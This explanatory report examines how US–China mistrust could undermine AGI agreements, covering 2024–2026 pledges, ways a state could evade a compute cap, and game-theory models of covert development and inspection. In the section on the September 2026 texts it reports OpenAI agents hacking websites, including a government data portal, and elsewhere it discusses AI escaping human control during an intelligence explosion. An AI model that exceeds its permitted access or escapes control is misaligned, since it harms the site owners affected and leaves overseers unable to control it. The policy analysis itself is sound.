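# How mistrust between the United States and China could undermine agreements on AGI

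## What the two governments have agreed, and what would count as evasion

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. The United States and China lead the world in AI, and people in both countries worry that AGI could escape human control or give whichever state gets it first a lasting advantage. To reduce these risks, the two governments could agree to limit how far or how fast either may go. Mistrust is an obstacle to such an agreement, because a government that expects its rival to cheat has a reason to cheat too. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that in September 2026 President Donald Trump called fears about AI a "sick conspiracy" meant to help China, while Chinese state-backed media treated similar warnings from an American company as a trick to help the United States.

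As of early December 2026, the United States and China have not agreed to limit AGI or to stop or slow any AI development. They have promised to talk about AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, and both have spoken, in rather different words, about keeping people in charge of AI. The claim that both countries would evade an AGI treaty is therefore a prediction, and may remain one for some time. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

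Most ideas for a limit start from compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run AI, because inspectors can count chips but not ideas. The limit could be a treaty or a political commitment. A treaty is a written agreement that binds states under international law, and the Vienna Convention of 1969, the standard statement of that law, requires the parties to carry it out in good faith. A political commitment is a promise without legal force, though a leader who breaks one may lose trust or bargaining power. The difference matters less in practice than it sounds, because no court can force either country to keep a treaty. Everything Washington and Beijing have announced on AI so far appears to be political commitment.

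### The promises from 2024 to 2026

The earliest agreement concerns nuclear weapons. In November 2024, six months after official AI talks in Geneva, President Joe Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed that the decision to use nuclear weapons must stay in human hands, according to *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report from Centrum.cz. Both governments included this point in their own summaries of the meeting. The promise covers only this decision, so it still allows AI in related tasks, such as early warning or advising the person who decides. It also does not limit how capable a model either country may build.

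Trump and Xi may have decided to open a regular dialogue on AI during Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, but the White House did not announce it prominently. In its fact sheet on the visit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), the White House reported that the leaders wanted "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", a phrase Xi has used since. The rest of the fact sheet was mostly about trade. Hindustan Times' summary, *White House fact sheet on Trump's China visit cites Iran agreement*, lists rare earths, aircraft, beef, poultry, and new boards for trade and investment, but nothing on AI.

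On 24 September, a spokesman for China's commerce ministry announced that the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI at the eighth round of their economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, names Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng and US treasury secretary Scott Bessent as the leaders of the two teams. Both men also handle the tariff talks. Their involvement gives the dialogue senior attention, but its link to the trade negotiations means it could end if the trade truce collapses.

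The leaders endorsed the arrangement during Xi's state visit to Washington that same week. The White House published its text late on Friday 25 September in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the State Council, China's cabinet, published its own on Saturday. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* sets the AI passages side by side, and they match almost clause for clause. Both include a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", a date for the next exchange, and "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The close match suggests that officials negotiated the wording together.

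Two differences remain between the American and Chinese statements. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and the State Council "in November 2026". The Americans also wrote "SI", for "super intelligence", where the Chinese wrote "AI". Trump thinks the word "artificial" makes the technology sound fake, and his administration now uses the new term for all AI. The White House said the two countries had agreed to use it, as The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reported. Beijing has not confirmed this. Its foreign ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording", in a statement quoted in Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

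Researchers use "superintelligence" for AI far beyond human ability in nearly all fields. Using the word more broadly may be no more than branding, but it could matter in a treaty. A ban on "superintelligence" would cover either a few future systems or every chatbot on sale, depending on the definition.

Neither September text limits development or defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which events would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. OpenAI, the American AI company, had already acknowledged that its autonomous agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, asked how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way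 if agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure instead.

Some on the Chinese side saw the same gap. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by 玉渊谭天, a commentary account close to Chinese state media, argued that an oral promise would not be enough. It called for the governments to agree on which events they must report, how soon and with what information, and what should follow if one of them failed to do so. A person involved in the Chinese negotiations had told the writer that time was very short in September and that the specifics would be left until November.

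Even a detailed version of this agenda would not cover AGI. Bessent's possible topics, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, were autonomous agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors. Those dangers threaten both countries, so they are the easy place to start. The leaders did not address each other's points on the separate question of how far each country may push its own models. Xi told Trump that the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). Two days later Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He put the American lead at a year or more and added,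 "I'm not looking to open it up", as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported. Each position suits the leader who took it, because sharing would help the country that is behind to catch up.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

Bessent raised expectations for the next summit, in the Chinese city of Shenzhen. In a speech on 10 November, he said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to AI chips. Trump and Xi met three days later.

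The American and Chinese accounts of this meeting differ more than those of September. On 20 November, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He counted this among the main achievements of the trip, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, noted that the pledge appeared in no written statement released after the talks. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also quotes a more general version from Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, which reported Xi telling Trump that the two countries should "prevent security risks associated with AI and ensure that AI remains under human control". The Chinese foreign ministry's summary did not mention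 limits on military systems either, according to Centrum.cz. The most concrete AI promise of the year is therefore known only from one American official's account of a conversation. His account may be true, but China could deny having made the promise without contradicting anything it has published.

Bessent's wording also shifted during the interview. He spoke first of "any military decisions", then of AI not being autonomous "for major military actions", and finally said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version would require a person to be involved when a drone chooses a target, while the last would let a general approve an operation in the morning and leave the machines to run it until night. Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the pledge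 would work. The details matter to the armed forces of both countries. Frudd (2026) reported in *Bessent* that the US secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in September. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's People's Liberation Army has sought to use AI to decide faster than its adversaries.

Trump's remarks that week are hard to reconcile. At the Shenzhen summit he rejected "any form of globalist regulation". Afterwards he said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", and on 20 November he announced "joint guardrails" without describing them. According to Frudd, he also said at the same press conference, "But whoever wins SI wins." He will probably discuss rules with Xi directly but not accept them from an international body. By contrast, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman had said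 in September that China wanted the United Nations at the centre of AI governance, as Yeni Şafak reported.

It is unclear whether the AI dialogue met in November. UDN gave the date as the 27th. The Korea Times had earlier taken the "next exchange" to mean the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, in which case it had already taken place. By 5 December neither government seems to have announced a session on the 27th or any result from one. Progress on a companion promise has also been slow. Beijing announced in September that the two militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communication. They met in Washington in early November to discuss crisis communication, but officials were still trying to finish the text that month, amid differing views inside the US administration, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). The next Trump–Xi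 meeting is due in December, at the G20 summit in Florida.

Outside government, Gilad Abiri has proposed that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. The proposal, made in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article in the Chinese financial publication Caixin, would be a step closer to a real limit and the first agenda item to put a duty on the companies that build the models.

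Very little would currently count as a breach. If a machine launched nuclear weapons on its own authority, that would break the 2024 promise. A government that refused to hold the dialogue or never set up the channel would break the September 2026 promise. If a government kept quiet about a runaway model, the other side could complain, but neither text requires a report. Building AGI in secret would not breach either agreement.

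### Four ways to escape a limit

Suppose the United States and China sign a treaty under which neither may use more than 100 units of compute in any single training run, each must declare its large data centres, and either may leave on six months' notice. Real proposals are more elaborate, but this hypothetical treaty is enough to distinguish four kinds of conduct that people often treat alike as cheating.

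**Secret violation.** A defence ministry builds a data centre inside a mountain, leaves it off the declared list and carries out a 300-unit training run there. This breaches both the cap and the duty to declare, even if the ministry sincerely believes that the other country has a hidden data centre too. An AI programme hidden from the other party in this way is a covert project. Under the Vienna Convention, a country can suspend or end a two-party treaty if the other side seriously breaches it, but it has to invoke the breach openly. Suspecting a breach does not entitle it to violate the treaty in secret.

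**Use of a loophole.** A company carries out three training runs of 90 units each, on mathematics, software and biology, and merges the results into a single model with 270 units of training behind it. No single run has passed 100 units, so the company has kept to the letter of the cap, and its government would say it has complied with the treaty. The other government would call this cheating. It would also have a legal case, because the Vienna Convention requires states to interpret a treaty in good faith and in light of its purpose, which here was plainly to prevent models of that size. From here on, "evasion" covers this conduct as well as secret violation, because in both the country escapes the limit while appearing to accept it.

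**Open withdrawal.** A government that announces it is leaving, waits out the six-month notice period and then starts a 300-unit run has not breached the agreement, however angry its rival may be. Starting the run in the second month would be a breach. The notice period matters because it gives the rival half a year to prepare. A political commitment usually has no notice period, so a president can abandon it immediately.

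A government is **hedging** if it obeys the treaty while preparing for the treaty to fail. It keeps every training run below 100 units and declares every site, but it also builds data centres that could handle 1,000 units, stockpiles chips and has its engineers rehearse the big run on small models, so that it could start within weeks if the treaty failed. This fully complies with these terms, because the cap applies to training runs and not to the capacity to carry them out. A stricter treaty could limit data centres too, which would make the same construction a breach. The rival would struggle to tell hedging from preparing to cheat, since both involve much the same buildings and satellite photographs would not show whether the government intended to race.

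## Why a lead in AI can seem worth more than a kept promise

A government considering a secret 300-unit training run has to weigh its promise against the benefits of the larger model. American and Chinese officials expect advanced AI to help their armed forces, their hackers and their economies, and much of that help would come from AI well short of AGI. Some in Washington also believe that the first country to reach AGI could gain a permanent lead over its rivals. If they are right, almost no penalty would be large enough to deter cheating.

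### What a lead could bring

Armed forces want AI partly because it could help them decide faster. A commander whose software turns satellite images and radio intercepts into a plan within minutes can act before the other side understands what is happening. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), adds that AI could plan further ahead than an opponent. A side that can foresee ten moves can lure an opponent that foresees only six onto a supply route that looks safe but turns out to be a trap on the eighth.

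AI could also speed up military science. In one thought experiment by Pruet and colleagues, AI makes research on detecting submarines ten times faster from 2030, so the field makes a century of progress by 2040. The United States relies on its missile submarines being hard to find, so that they could still retaliate if a nuclear attack destroyed its other weapons. Pruet and colleagues concede that there are few measurements of AI's effect on science.

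AI becomes useful sooner in cyber operations, where a model needs no factory or new weapon. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, Andrew Lohn (2026) told a congressional advisory commission in April that the leading models were starting to give a tactical advantage, especially in cybersecurity. A Chinese attacker had already used Anthropic's models, with ordinary hacking tools, for a series of attacks on real targets. But Lohn thought a large boost to Chinese hacking was still more hypothetical than real.

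The economic gain from a lead may be larger. Pruet and colleagues cite a model in which AI doubles world productivity in three years if AGI needs a training run only 2,500 times larger than the largest so far. Pat Fitch, deputy director of the Los Alamos laboratory, told them a country that "goes quiet" and uses its lead to put fusion power on the grid could "own the economy of the world".

### How a small lead could become decisive

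The strongest reason to race concerns AI that improves AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reconstruct the case for racing in order to attack it. The prize is a decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined as an advantage large enough for "complete world domination". The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers can build AGI soon.
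2. As they approach it, AI systems take over more and more of the work of building better AI.
3. Each generation then produces the next one sooner, in what researchers call an intelligence explosion.
4. The country in front gets to this stage first, so it pulls further ahead even if its rival works just as hard.
5. It turns its better AI into new science, industry and weapons before the rival can respond, and can then dictate terms.

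To illustrate the fourth step with invented numbers, suppose one country is six months ahead and AI makes research five times faster once it reaches a certain level. The rival reaches that level six months after the leader. By then the leader has made 30 months' worth of progress at the old speed, so its lead has grown from six months' work to 30. The same calculation applies to two equal countries if one of them breaks a treaty and starts six months early.

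The second step has already begun. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. It is unclear how far this can go. Each improvement may be harder to find than the last, in which case the acceleration would fade.

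### Why the lead might not be decisive

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any country could get far enough ahead in AI to dominate its rival. Very advanced AI might overpower a country that still had today's models, but the rival would probably have AI only slightly worse than the leader's. The leader would need a large and lasting lead.

A lead in AI is hard to keep because followers can copy the leader's model. They can train their own models on its outputs (distillation) or steal the model itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at about two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five would stop the most determined state. Copying would be a weaker safeguard against a lasting lead if the project were covert, because rivals cannot distil a model that is not on sale or steal one that they do not know about.

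Institutions are also slow to use new technology. Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that an armed force offered AI can be like a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* (2026) similarly argues that armed forces take years to absorb AI, so a lead of a few months means little on the battlefield. A country would still need factories to build the drones its AI designed. But this objection has much less force in cyber operations, and even less in AI research, where developers already use their own models.

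The rival could also sabotage the leader's data centres or even bomb them. And the leader might lose control of its own AI during an intelligence explosion, in which case no government would have the advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not regard any of these objections as conclusive. For example, AI might find much more efficient ways to train AI, giving the leader a large lead after all.

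Much therefore depends on whether AI's benefits arrive gradually or suddenly. Pruet and colleagues argue that the country that is behind can safely wait if the benefits arrive gradually, but has a reason to attack before it is too late if they arrive suddenly. The leading country wants to keep its lead in either case. Neither government can be sure which case it faces, and even a modest chance of sudden benefits could make keeping a promise seem risky.

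### How large the American lead is

American models are probably between four and nine months ahead of Chinese ones. The most fully explained estimate comes from CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre. In April it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested. CAISI estimated how capable each of 35 models was, and how hard each task in 16 sets of tests was, based on which tasks each model solved. DeepSeek's model performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months old. The tests that DeepSeek chose to report put it only two months behind. CAISI belongs to one of the competing governments, but it committed to its tests in advance, and two of them were not public.

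Other estimates in months are similar. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index, found an average gap of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14. The UK's AI Security Institute put the best openly released Chinese models four to seven months behind in July 2026, compared with six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Shortly before the Beijing summit in May, Chris McGuire gave the same eight-month figure as CAISI in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, but did not explain it. McGuire worked on AI policy towards China in the Biden White House and wants tighter export controls.

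Some reports make the gap sound much smaller. Stanford University's AI Index found that the best American model led by just 2.7 percent in March 2026, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*, and in October China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a figure of around 3 percent. These figures compare test scores, which do not convert neatly into time. For example, Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* reported that Anthropic's best model scored about 17 percent higher than GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Zhipu released in June, but that a Western model had reached GLM-5.2's level only four months before its release.

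The measured gap also depends on the test. Havard Tveit Ihle, a Norwegian defence researcher quoted in the same article, found Chinese models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. He suspects that Chinese labs train for the public tests, perhaps without meaning to. But GLM-5.2 also beat a two-month-old OpenAI model on an exam too new for anyone to have trained for.

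The gap also changes with every release. In July, Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world on one index, and *China just erased America's AI lead* (Axios, 2026) suggested that the American lead might have collapsed. By mid-September Kimi K3 was ninth, according to *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (The Korea Times, 2026). Meanwhile, a joint test by the British and American institutes had found it well below the newest models at cyber tasks. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the gap could reach nine months.

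All these estimates cover only models that outsiders can test, so they would not include a covert project. Anthropic kept its Mythos model from the public in April, and Carlos Perez, a security specialist quoted by The Cipher Brief, pointed out that China also has unreleased models.

The gap in compute is wider, but the two available estimates measure different things. McGuire wrote that China would produce only about 2 percent as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026, again without giving a method. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, used industry shipment data to project that China would have 4.6 million AI chips at the end of 2025, about a third of the United States' 14.3 million. China's total includes 2.7 million American chips made for the Chinese market but leaves out smuggled ones, and the comparison does not account for American chips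 being more powerful on average. McGuire's figure covers only a single year of production, so both estimates could be correct.

For a secret violation, a country's total number of chips may matter less than how many it can bring together for one project. CSIS judged that China could already match the largest American training runs of the time, which used about 100,000 chips. It expected matching the largest runs to become much harder by 2030, when a single model might need millions of chips.

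### What leaders say about slowing down

Trump has said he would accept rules on AI as long as the United States kept its lead. In November he told CBS News he did not mind guardrails, but "I don't wanna put us in a deep second position", according to Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026). He added, wrongly, that China "has no guardrails"; Beijing has complex rules on how companies and the public may use AI. In early October, about a week after Xi's visit to Washington, Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety and announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six American technology companies, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

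Xi sounds more cautious. At the White House in September, he said the two countries should ensure that AI's development is "always under human control", according to The Business Times' *'Under human control': Xi urges AI safeguards at White House summit* (2026). Over the summer he had called for more laws, monitoring and emergency planning. But a country can do all of this and still build more capable models as fast as it can. When Amodei proposed that the industry slow down, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold China back and protect an American monopoly, as quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. A country in second place has good reason to be suspicious of a freeze, because a freeze would keep it there.

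Amodei argues that the United States can slow down only as much as its lead allows, because Chinese projects will overtake democracies that slow down by more than their lead. He also wrote that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. By the estimates above, the American lead is too short to allow that much delay, so a slowdown that long would require China to slow down as well.

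The alternative is to lengthen the lead. McGuire thinks stricter export controls could stretch it to 18 or 24 months, and that Beijing would then negotiate seriously out of fear of American AI. Zilan Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, doubts that any lead would be enough. When she asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States had to be before it could relax, nobody had a clear answer. She concluded that the implicit answer was "the larger, the better". McGuire's plan could also backfire, because a Chinese government that feared American AI would have more reason to start a covert project.

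### Whether Beijing is racing to AGI

Chinese official documents mostly emphasize using AI. The State Council's "AI Plus" guidelines of August 2025 set targets for the adoption of AI devices and agents, more than 70 percent by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030, but no date for reaching AGI. The Politburo, the Communist Party's senior leadership body, did call for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng* in April 2023, but the phrase can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI.

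Lohn argues that the two countries have different goals. American companies put building the most capable AI above almost everything else, while China wants its models to reach as many users as possible, so its companies give away cheap models that are good enough for most purposes. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite, found in 2025 that neither China's public rhetoric nor its known investments supported the idea that it was racing to AGI.

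Others read Beijing's aims differently. US intelligence agencies reported in March 2026 that China wants to replace the United States as the world leader in AI by 2030. McGuire believes fear of falling further behind drives Chinese policy, and CSIS expected Beijing to pool its chips so that at least one Chinese lab could nearly match the American ones. But leadership in AI could mean either having the most widely used models or building the first AGI, and CSIS was making a prediction, with little evidence that Beijing had pooled its chips.

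China's spending and purchases fit Lohn's view somewhat better. American private investment in AI was more than 20 times China's disclosed private investment in 2025, although Stanford warned that the comparison leaves out much Chinese state money. In April 2026, after Washington had loosened some limits on chip sales, the US commerce secretary told the Senate that China had bought none of the newly permitted chips. A government rushing to reach AGI would probably have bought them, but one preparing for a longer contest might refuse them to help its own chipmakers.

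Chinese companies are less patient than Beijing. Zhipu advertised GLM-5.2 as "a step closer to frontier intelligence". When Elon Musk predicted that China would match the best current models by early 2027, Zhipu's co-founder replied that it would not take that long. In both China and the United States, companies are doing most of the racing. If Beijing mainly wants AI in factories and offices, a cap on the largest training runs would do fairly little to hold it back today. That could change quickly if its leaders came to think that AGI was close.

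### Who pushes for speed and who for restraint

The White House and the Pentagon both favour moving quickly on AI. In January, Hegseth, the secretary of war, signed an "AI Acceleration Strategy". After Kimi K3 appeared, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, argued that the United States must not let excessive regulation slow it down.

It is harder to tell where the companies stand. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI supported Amodei's call to slow down, and OpenAI also agreed to let independent evaluators inside. Yet all of them earn money from more capable models, and some have used China as an argument against regulation. OpenAI told the US government that certain copyright rules would hurt the country's chances in the race. Amodei himself wants to limit China's access to chips, which would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

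Outsiders know much less about the arguments inside the Chinese government. China's armed forces have an obvious interest in speed. The Cipher Brief describes fast-moving drone programmes and a system that lets the state draw civilian AI companies into military work. According to McGuire, the United States sent technical experts to the 2024 Geneva talks, while China sent diplomats who complained about export controls. This is one side's account, but it suggests that access to chips mattered more to the Chinese delegation than safety.

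The main Chinese pressure for restraint probably comes from the party's wish to control information. Lohn notes that Beijing worries about the views foreign developers might build into their models, and that it places strict requirements on its own developers. Some Chinese companies have also deliberately reduced their models' hacking abilities, according to Khaleej Times. But they say little about safety problems. Kyle Chan of Brookings told AFP that Chinese labs are "scared of revealing things that might hurt their reputation" when they already struggle to win trust abroad. As a result, Beijing lacks the kind of public warning that Amodei gave in the United States.

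## When secret development pays

A government deciding whether to break an AGI treaty has to guess what its rival will do, while the rival makes the same guess about it. Game theory, the mathematics of such decisions, can show which beliefs would make cheating sensible and how much checking it would take to change that. It cannot predict what the United States or China will choose.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma

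Suppose both countries have signed a treaty, and each now either pauses or secretly advances. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) assigns a payoff, or score, to each possible outcome. Gan calls the two countries the leader and the follower. At present, the leader would be the United States and the follower would be China.

| | China pauses | China advances |
|---|---|---|
| United States pauses | 2.5 each | US 0.6, China 3.2 |
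| United States advances | US 3.2, China 0.6 | 1.0 each |

If China pauses, the United States gets a payoff of 3.2 by advancing and 2.5 by pausing. If China advances, the United States gets 1.0 by advancing and 0.6 by pausing. Advancing is better in both cases, and the same is true for China. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries advance and get 1.0 each, although they would get 2.5 each if both paused. Trust would not solve it, because even a government that was certain its rival would keep its word would do better by cheating.

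Suppose each government thinks that rushing ahead alone would probably end in a disaster with its own AI, so the payoff from an unanswered secret advance falls to 2.0 while the other payoffs stay the same. The United States now prefers to pause if China pauses, but it still prefers to advance if China advances. This is a trust dilemma, because each country wants to do whatever the other does. With these payoffs, a government should pause if it thinks there is at least a 44 percent chance that its rival will pause too. Below that, it should advance secretly, even though it would prefer that both countries pause.

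Mistrust therefore matters most in a trust dilemma. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the race to superintelligence is one. They reason that countries race because they believe superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that this same belief implies the race is extremely dangerous. It could start a war between great powers, or end with nobody in control of the AI. This argument is persuasive only if governments accept both points, and a government could easily believe in the military advantage while doubting the danger.

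The two countries face either a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma, depending on how the benefit of getting AGI first compares with the danger of speeding up. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) reduces this comparison to one inequality. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AGI is worth 10 to the country that gets it first and 2 to the other. If both develop it at the same pace, each has a 50 percent chance of being first, but a country that speeds up alone has a 75 percent chance. Speeding up then gains it a quarter of the difference between 10 and 2, which is 2. It also makes the resulting AGI more dangerous for everyone. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if this added danger reduces the expected value for each of them by less than 2, and in a trust dilemma if the reduction is more than 2.

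In this model, no danger is large enough to make a country hold back alone. Abraham and colleagues assume that the full danger arises as soon as one country speeds up, so a country that expects its rival to speed up cannot reduce the danger by going slowly. They acknowledge that two hurried projects might be more dangerous than one, which would change the result.

Each country can also deter cheating by threatening to speed up permanently if it catches the other, since a short-term gain may not be worth a long race. But Abraham and colleagues point out that AGI arrives only once, and the threat is worthless after that. The threat works best while AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given year, and it works only if both countries benefit enough from the cautious pace in the meantime. So a promise that both governments easily keep when AGI seems 20 years away could become much weaker once AGI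 seems two years away.

### The commitment problem

Political scientists met a similar puzzle in explaining war. Fighting destroys things the two sides could have shared, so there is usually a deal both would prefer. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gave two main reasons why rational states fight anyway. They may hide or exaggerate their strength, or they may be unable to make believable promises, which is known as the commitment problem. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, traced this problem to large and rapid shifts in power.

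Suppose two equally strong countries dispute a territory worth 100, and a war would destroy 20 of that. Each has an even chance of winning the remaining 80, so war today is worth 40 to each. Next year one country will be so much stronger that it would win nine times out of ten, so it could demand at least 72 and leave its rival at most 28. The weakening country therefore does better by fighting now. The rising country would willingly promise to keep sharing the territory equally, since 50 is better than 40, but next year it will be able to take more, and nobody can hold it to the promise. It could offer some compensation in advance, but not enough if the shift in power is large enough.

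If a lead in AI would let one government dictate terms to the other, neither can credibly promise not to use such a lead, however sincere it is today. An online essay, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, argues that this creates a significant risk of pre-emptive war before either state reaches superintelligence. A covert project is a much less drastic response to the same fear. A government with no wish to dominate anyone might start one to avoid depending on its rival's good behaviour later.

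Better information does not necessarily make peace more likely. In Powell's example, Britain in the 1930s was unsure at first how much Hitler wanted, and became more willing to fight as it learned that it could not satisfy him. Inspectors could show that China and the United States were both obeying a treaty this year, but not what either would do with a decisive lead.

### How fear of losing control changes the choice

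If both governments feared losing control of AI badly enough, they could each want to pause for selfish reasons. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculated how strong that fear would have to be. Most of them are philosophers, and two work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence. Their model has two countries, which each race or pause, and four variables:

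- The capability gap is how far one country is ahead, which affects its chance of winning.
- The winner's advantage runs from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the loser gets nothing.
- The cost of losing control is measured against the benefit of winning safely. A cost of 5 means that losing control would be five times as bad as a safe win would be good.
- Technological uncertainty covers doubt about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. When it is high, being ahead or cutting corners does less to decide who wins.

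A country that races moves faster than one that pauses, but if it wins, it has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its AI. Pausing removes that risk. Roussel and colleagues chose 15 percent after looking at surveys of AI researchers. In one survey, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome.

The results fall into four "worlds". In *Preemption* both countries race, and in *Safe Harmony* both pause. *Trust* is the trust dilemma described above. In *Subversion* the leader pauses because it is likely to win anyway and fears a disaster, while the follower races because this is its chance to overtake. The table applies the paper's formulas to a winner-takes-all contest with low uncertainty. In the right-hand column, the leader has an 88 percent chance of winning if both countries make the same choice.

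| World | Cost of losing control, countries level | Cost of losing control, one clearly ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | below 1.6 | below 1.4 |
| Trust | 1.6 to 8.9 | does not occur |
| Subversion | does not occur | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Safe Harmony | above 8.9 | above 3.6 |

If the two countries were equally advanced, each would pause regardless of what the other did only if it thought losing control was almost nine times as bad as winning is good. A government that equates losing control with human extinction might well think so. When that ratio is between 1.6 and 8.9, each country's choice depends on whether it expects the other to pause, so inspections would help most in this range. If one country has a clear lead, the range in which they need to trust each other is narrower, but the country behind has a stronger reason to cheat.

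The thresholds fall if winning matters less. If the loser keeps 30 percent of the value of a win, countries that are level in the race leave *Preemption* at a cost of 0.8 and reach *Safe Harmony* at 5.9. Doubling the technological uncertainty lowers the second threshold even more, to 2.2, because a sprint is then less likely to decide the race.

Roussel and colleagues believe governments are moving towards a pause because fear of losing control has grown. They cite open letters from researchers, American opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's AI safety summit in 2023, and the government safety institutes that followed. Most of this evidence is Western and from 2023 to 2025, and it shows little about what the leaders think. Trump's "sick conspiracy" remark in September 2026 does not suggest that he sees losing control as a very serious danger.

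A pause in this model is also easier to keep than a treaty would be. The countries choose only once, and the model leaves out inspectors, secret projects and any chance to respond. A model would need all three to test whether verification could sustain an agreement.

### How much checking would deter a secret project

Gan's model does this, and it calculates its four payoffs from a few numbers. A country's survival is worth 1 to it, and control over the future is worth another 4, which the two countries split equally unless one of them succeeds in advancing secretly. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2.

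- Both pause: 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5
- Advance without an answer: 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2
- Both race: 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0
- Wait while the rival advances: 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

Now suppose inspectors may discover a secret advance. If they find it in time, the honest country restarts its programme and both countries end up racing, with a payoff of 1.0 each. A cheater therefore gains 0.7 if it succeeds (3.2 instead of 2.5) and loses 1.5 if the inspectors catch it (1.0 instead of 2.5). Cheating no longer brings an expected gain once the chance of getting caught reaches 0.7 divided by 2.2, or about 32 percent. Inspectors can miss two cheaters out of three and still deter both governments, because a cheater loses about twice as much if caught as it gains if it succeeds.

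The inspectors have to find the project within the response window, the time a country has to answer a rival's secret advance before it becomes decisive. Gan measures monitoring by *m*, the average number of findings per month that inspectors would make if there were something to find. Over a window of *w* months, the chance of at least one finding is 1 − e^(−*mw*). Setting this equal to 32 percent gives the deterrence formula:

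*m* ≥ ln(2.2 / 1.5) / *w* = 0.383 / *w*

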